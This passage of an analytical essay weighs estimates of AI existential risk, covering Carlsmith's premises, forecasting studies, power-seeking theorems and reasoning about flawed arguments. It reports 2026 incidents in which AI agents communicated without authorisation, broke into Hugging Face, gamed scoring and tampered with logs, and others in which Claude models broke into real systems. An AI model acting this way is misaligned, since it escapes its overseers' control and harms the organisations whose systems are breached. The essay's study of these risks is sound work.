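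The second and third escapes are the most likely to be linked. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy and a 30% chance that it is hard, and that any serious approach has a 95% chance of working if it is easy but a 12% chance if it is hard. Ordinary training then works about 70% of the time, as in the table. But if it fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods succeed falls from 70% to about 22%. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to nearly 7%. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that better methods would be so much better that they might well work even where ordinary training had failed.

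Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages omit, such as people gradually handing over control to stay competitive. Bentham's Bulldog had considered one other route, deliberate misuse, and given it a separate 8% chance.

Harms spent much of one section arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings, could not produce safe systems. A reader then pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably used the term loosely to mean present-day alignment methods in general. Harms added a note conceding that, if so, much of the section might fail. A premise audit would have caught the ambiguity, because one of its steps is to fix the meaning of each term.

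The same arithmetic also challenges the pessimists. Someone who accepts these five stages and is 95% sure of catastrophe must think that each way of escaping has, on average, a 99% chance of failing. Harms answers that he and the book's two authors are so pessimistic because they have looked for solutions for years and found none. He agrees that a newcomer who read only this short book should not end up as confident as they are. This position is reasonable, but it leaves other people unable to check most of the evidence for their high estimates.

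### Would a capable system want power?

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, about 1 in 5 million. He put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. One of his main complaints was that Carlsmith gave too little positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so capable systems will tend to seek it.

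In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to supply that argument. For example, suppose an AI system can go left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, which lets it choose among three. If we assign the system an objective by scoring the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to score highest, so going right is best for three-quarters of objectives. Similarly, if being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves 999 others within reach, staying on is best for 99.9% of objectives.

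Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not show that real AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Developers don't pick objectives at random, and one who trains a system to switch off on request is deliberately aiming for the 0.1%. The theorem describes the best possible choice for an objective, but a trained system may behave in ways that fall well short of it. A system can also keep its options open without taking anything from anyone, as people usually do when they save money.

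These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a proof of the third or fourth premise, but they are not enough to justify an estimate of 0.1%. If an argument for a claim fails, a reader should return to the probability the claim had without it, which may still be substantial. Carlsmith's case relies less on the theorem than on the difficulty of controlling what a trained system aims at. Someone whose estimate is as low as Thorstad's must either be confident that developers will solve this problem or start with a strong presumption against such claims.

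### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists referred by the foundation Open Philanthropy and people close to it, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

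By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

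The two groups agreed about much of the future. Both put the chance that AI would surpass people in almost all economically important mental work by 2100 at nearly 90%. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements are about forecasts or causes, like most of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests.

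The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

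Some of this follows from probability theory, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. Someone who thinks a finding is unlikely can expect to change their mind very little on average, even if the finding would change it a lot. For at least half of the participants, the best question was about as informative as one with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes to such a question would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%.

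The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help people forecast and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Nobody knows which approach produces better forecasts on a question like this one. The institute hopes to learn something in 2030, when most of the questions will have answers, though accuracy about 2030 may not carry over to 2100.

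### A low forecast, three years on

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used ten steps to argue in 2023 that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They defined transformative AI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, without costing more than human workers. They estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

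| Step | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Much closer |
| AI learns new work faster than humans do | 40% | Some progress |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 to run | 16% | Open for the full range of work |
| Cheap, capable robots are made in large numbers | 60% | Not yet |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Under way |
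| Regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions each fail to derail progress | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% | None has derailed it |

The product of the steps' probabilities is 0.4%. The first step has advanced furthest. AI agents have translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, and AI has begun to speed up research on AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026.

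The forecast stays low even after updating for this, because the steps on costs, robots and chips have a combined probability of only 4%. Treating the first two steps as certain raises the product to 1.7%. Getting through the first three and a half years raises it further, to about 2%, if the risk from the five dangers in the last row was spread evenly over the whole period.

The multiple-stage fallacy is also most likely in those three steps. AI that can do research could help design cheaper chips and better robots, so success in the first two steps should make the next three more likely. If each of those three had an 80% probability, the total would be about 23%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did say that their numbers were conditional. Someone who thinks factories and power stations take decades to build, whoever designs them, can still defend low probabilities.

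In any case, their forecast is little evidence about catastrophe, because Carlsmith's first premise requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. A system could meet that standard without being able to repair a roof for $25 an hour.

### Which premises have evidence now?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can study separately, such as whether AI systems know when they are in training and whether misaligned systems seek power. Several of these claims were hypothetical when Carlsmith wrote. By late 2026 Carlsmith's first two premises looked true or nearly true, because AI systems can do expert work and carry out long plans, and companies plainly have strong incentives to build them. The least certain part is how well the systems understand power.

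This table shows how much the products change if we treat those two premises as certain and keep everyone's other numbers the same. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, doubted that AI systems would seek power as readily as Carlsmith supposed.

| Forecaster | Product of all six premises | Product if the first two are certain |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.3% |
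| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 10% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |

The disagreement is almost as wide as before. People who gave low estimates mostly did so because they doubted the later premises, so rapid progress in AI is not enough to refute their estimates. It may still affect those premises indirectly. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise allowed for up to 50 years of safety research, and there will be much less time for that if the dangerous systems arrive soon.

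The clearest evidence on the third and fourth premises comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company on behalf of METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a summary by Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on every problem within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

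The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. That fits the modest version of instrumental convergence, in which a system takes unauthorized access because it helps with its task. This evidence comes from systems that a leading company chose to build, and it doesn't depend on a theorem about random objectives. The sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for real demonstrations like this, so by their own standards they should be somewhat more worried now. But the agents didn't copy themselves to escape shutdown, and trying to do better on a test is far short of trying to rule people.

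Other incidents support a similar reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models in those four cases had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do if they knew the systems were real. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, although an earlier search had missed one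 of the four.

None of these incidents did anything like a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth premise as Carlsmith stated it remains untested. He expected smaller failures to come first and thought people might respond by fixing the problem. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree on the fifth premise because they disagree about whether people will respond well enough, and after only a few months it is too soon to judge.

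Companies now argue the opposite, that their systems are safe, and their argument is also a long chain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. Among these are claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has thought of the relevant threats. Not every claim is essential, because some describe safeguards that would limit the harm if others failed. But the conclusion still depends on many things going right, which is the pattern Soares describes.

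Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, audited this chain for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

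The best support for the safety argument, the limits of the models' abilities, is also the least likely to last. METR's two reviews both conclude that the danger in July 2026 was low, but one relies mainly on those limits, and the other finds it plausible that the models had already passed an early warning threshold. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

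## How much weight should go to the chance that the whole argument is wrong?

When a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that number depends on an argument that may contain an unnoticed flaw (argument failure). The chance of such a flaw is nearly always far greater than one in a billion, so readers should not simply adopt the report's number.

### Correcting a very small risk

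Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what to believe instead. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. By the law of total probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers have to estimate the rest. Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that a catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then

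P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The next table applies the same two guesses to other estimates.

| Probability of catastrophe in the report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
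| 10% | 9.99% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% |

In every row, the correction moves the estimate a thousandth of the way towards the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. This barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it makes an estimate of one in a billion many times larger. The correction also matters at the other extreme, as in the last row, where the chance of escaping the catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in 1,000.

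Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument changes middling estimates little only if a flaw is unlikely, and in speculative arguments it often isn't. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of disaster, but a reader thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed and would put the risk at 2% without it. The reader's estimate should then be 46%. The same correction applies to very low estimates of AI risk, such as Thorstad's 1 in 5 million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000.

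### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's mechanics. The model applies it to a particular case, such as one asteroid's path, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculation is correct, then

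P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

This version assumes that a slip in the calculation is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one kind of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

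For the frequency of failure, Ord and colleagues rely on rough comparisons:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the articles in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the times they gave a drug.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

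These figures are a good reason to distrust a probability of one in a billion, but they don't give a failure rate for any particular argument. Many small errors leave a conclusion intact, while journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody has noticed. None of the samples consists of speculative arguments, which may fail more often. The simulation argument had a mathematical gap for eight years before anyone published a patch.

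### The black hole under Geneva

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

Physicists argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying them. For an earlier American collider, one analysis used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year, but it took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times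 the analysis's limit on the risk.

The safety case for that collider did have a flaw. After the machine had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, but it relies on anthropic reasoning and a complex model of how planets form.

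The main analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each of which still works if the ones before it fail:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once.
2. If they didn't decay, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have left some stuck inside the Earth long ago.
3. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, any that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

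If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They share some physics, so the true chance is probably higher, but backup arguments like these are the best protection against a hidden flaw.

Ord and colleagues still didn't think the safety report settled the question. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If we should accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second half of the formula, P(X|not A) × P(not A), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

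That last number is the weak point, as Ord and colleagues admit, because nobody has much idea what it should be. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, so someone who thought stable, matter-absorbing black holes were extremely improbable before reading any safety report could defend a figure well below 0.15%, but would need to give reasons. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this, like humanity's survival so far, is only weak evidence about such small risks.

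Some critics said that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, and readers should then take the report's one in a billion at face value, the risk is still 0.9 × 10^−9 + 0.1 × 10^−6, or about one in 10 million. But that 90% could also be wrong, and it isn't obvious where to stop doubting.

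### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise* of 1739, Hume argued that we should never stop lowering our confidence in an argument to allow for our own errors. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people misapply them. So someone who has finished a calculation should consider how often they have gone wrong before, and lower their confidence to match. That estimate of their own reliability is fallible too, so they should check it and lower their confidence again. These checks never end, and Hume thought that repeated reductions must eventually shrink any confidence, however great, to nothing.

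Hume thought people couldn't stop believing things, so he did not conclude that they should. He argued that after one or two rounds of checking, the mind has to strain and the doubts have less effect. He took this to show that belief depends more on feeling and habit than on reason.

*Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called the argument one of the worst ever to fool a genius. But Millican reports in *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that most people who have written about it in recent decades think it at least partly defensible, though he disagrees with them.

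One problem with Hume's argument is that endless reductions in confidence don't have to bring it to zero. If the first check lowers someone's confidence by a quarter, the next by a ninth of what remains, the next by a sixteenth of what then remains, and so on, it never falls below half of where it started. Hume could reply that he sees no reason for the reductions to shrink so quickly.

A better objection, which goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, is that a further check needn't lower confidence at all. Suppose I solve an equation and know that I get such equations right 95% of the time. Then I start to doubt the 95%. If my true reliability is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, the probability that my answer is right is still 95%, even though I am less sure how reliable I am. Hume's argument requires that my estimate of my own reliability be too high on average at every check, and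 he gives no reason to expect that.

Millican goes further and denies that reason requires the extra checks. If a wrong answer to the equation would cost me $1,000, it makes sense to ask how reliable I am, because with a 5% chance of error I should pay up to $50 for insurance. To check that estimate of my reliability in turn, I would need new information, such as a record of how accurate my past estimates of it had been. This seems right, and it still allows the first check, which is the one Ord and colleagues ask for.

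### A long walk in small steps

That single check can cause trouble even without a regress. Most philosophers would like to say that if you have good reason to believe something, you also have good reason to believe whatever you competently deduce from it. This fails for arguments with many premises, because small doubts about the premises can add up, as in Adams's theorem. But a valid step from a single premise looks safe, since its conclusion can't be less probable than the premise.

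Schechter (2013), in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, argues that correctly deducing a conclusion from justified beliefs doesn't always justify believing it. Someone might make 10,000 simple deductions in a row, each from the conclusion of the last, and get every one right. If people make a mistake on such steps one time in 10,000, this person should think there is a 63% chance of having made one somewhere. Schechter concludes that it would be irresponsible to believe the final line, even though no particular step was at fault. He thinks confidence should fall very slightly with every step, even a valid one.

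One reply, which Schechter adapts from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is that the person does have good reason to believe the conclusion, since every step was correct, but lacks good reason to believe that their reasoning was sound. Schechter answers with a case from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then realises the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to cause mistakes the pilot wouldn't notice. In fact the pilot is fine and the calculation is right. Turning the plane without checking would still be reckless, and it is hard to explain why if the pilot's belief is fully justified. González de Prado's *Dispossessing Defeat* also defends caution when the original reasoning was perfectly good.

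There may be no neutral rule for when to give in to doubts about one's own reasoning. Schoenfield (2022) argues that reasoning aimed at truth can't settle when to defer to them. Such doubts are also hard to describe. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that someone who is more than 99% sure of a diagnosis, and knows it, can't coherently also think there is a 5% chance that this confidence is misplaced. A doctor who hasn't slept for 36 hours should become less sure, but it is hard to say what reasoning would get her there, because a coherent doctor could never have had the doubt.

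Schechter's worry may also apply to the rules for checking one's reasoning, since those rules can go wrong too. He says people should check as much as is reasonable given their time and ability, and then stop, and I find it hard to improve on that advice.

For most speculative arguments, slips of this kind are a minor problem. At a rate of one slip in 10,000 steps, a 20-step argument has only about a 0.2% chance of containing one, and a false premise is much more likely.

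### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A reader who can't find a flaw in an argument still has to decide whether to act on it. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky compares two ways of deciding. Someone using sequence thinking makes a best guess at each step of one argument and accepts whatever follows. Someone using cluster thinking considers several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits the weight of any that are very uncertain.

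Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then lowers the estimates to account for doubt. The vaccination charity's estimate is halved twice, leaving a quarter. The space charity's is cut by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving 1 part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and guesses about the value of colonising space can easily be that high. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour but chooses the vaccination charity, which does better on the more reliable perspectives.

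Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for making the final choice, mainly because one bad number can ruin a sequence. Robin Hanson's case for cryonics has ten steps, each with a probability of 50 to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is useless. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping off something high. A firm limit on strange conclusions would help, but marking the argument down won't help much, because the drunk person has to guess how far to mark it down.

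Oddly, under this limit, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. In terms of expected value, that is right only if the bigger claim is 10,000 times less likely to be true. Sometimes it may be, since absurdly large numbers often come from mistakes, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

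Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them.

### Refusing to be persuaded

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history and found it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. After reading other cranks, who were just as convincing and contradicted one another, he decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors, even when he couldn't answer their critics.

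Bayes' rule supports ignoring a convincing argument if false arguments in the field sound exactly as convincing as true ones. A small difference changes little. If Alexander would find 90% of true theories convincing and 60% of false ones, a convincing case raises a theory's probability from 1% to only 1.5%. The rule doesn't support his further claim that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility of being wrong, because an argument that carries no information should leave that possibility at its earlier probability, which was above zero.

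Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He says he has never heard a coherent refutation of the doomsday or simulation arguments, or met anyone who lives by them. Those cases are harder than Velikovsky's because no professors have a record of being right about doomsday.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some people argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else because so many people could live in the future. Bentham's Bulldog starts from an estimate that there could be 10^52 happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of future people is 10^48, and lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 saves an expected 10^28 lives.

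Thorstad objects to where the 0.01% comes from. In his view, people who can't show that a claim about the far future is true often give it a small probability instead, without any new evidence, and rely on the size of the stakes to outweigh the low probability. His main target is the idea that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become tiny and stay tiny. The case for huge benefits needs something like this. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would add just one century.

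In its strong form, the idea is that the risk is now 10 to 20% a century, will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less, and will stay there for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000. He compares it with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Anyone can invent such futures, and most must have minute probabilities because they can't all come true. He adds that each further appeal to a small probability shrinks the benefit again, so nobody can make such appeals many times.

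The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replies that he was making a point about how to combine models, not defending any particular number. Suppose an action is worth 1 unit on a model with a probability of 99%, and a million units on a model with a probability of 1%. The average is about 10,000, so critics have to show that the second model's probability is negligible, not just that the model is probably false. Chappell also denies that sceptics may treat their own starting probabilities as the default.

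Chappell is right about the averaging, but as Thorstad says, it can't supply the 1%. The formula for argument failure makes extreme confidence difficult for both of them to justify. A good-looking argument against the time of perils isn't reason enough to give it a probability of 10^−15, since the argument is far more likely than that to be flawed. A very low number can be reasonable when a claim is one of countless similar rivals, like a ticket in an enormous lottery. That describes the time of carols, but it fits the time of perils less well, because many different histories would count as a time of perils and people have an obvious motive to bring one about. Even then, a large possible future isn't enough unless somebody also shows that a particular action would make it more likely.

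### If the strange conclusion is true

Suppose one of these arguments is right, and a danger that nobody can test in advance will kill everyone unless people act now. A sequence thinker is the most likely to act, but can still miss the danger by giving one step far too low a probability. Someone who does act may act on a faulty version of the idea. Karnofsky thinks new ideas are usually flawed at first, and gives GiveWell's own early estimates of the cost of saving a life as an example.

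A cluster thinker will give the danger a modest share of attention and wait for firmer support. Karnofsky admits he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, such as how much further aid goes in poor countries and which global catastrophes to worry about most. He accepted them when he learned how much research lay behind them. Research on a danger that nobody can test may never become firm enough to persuade a cluster thinker.

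Alexander's policy does worse, because someone who has stopped listening to arguments won't respond to a better one. It also works only if other people don't adopt it. He acknowledges that only people who still take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

Thorstad's demand for evidence fails if the evidence comes late or the starting probability is too low. Suppose we observe something that is a million times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. This would raise a starting probability of 1% to 99.99%, but it would raise a starting probability of 10^−15 only to one in a billion, and someone who started that low would not change what they do.
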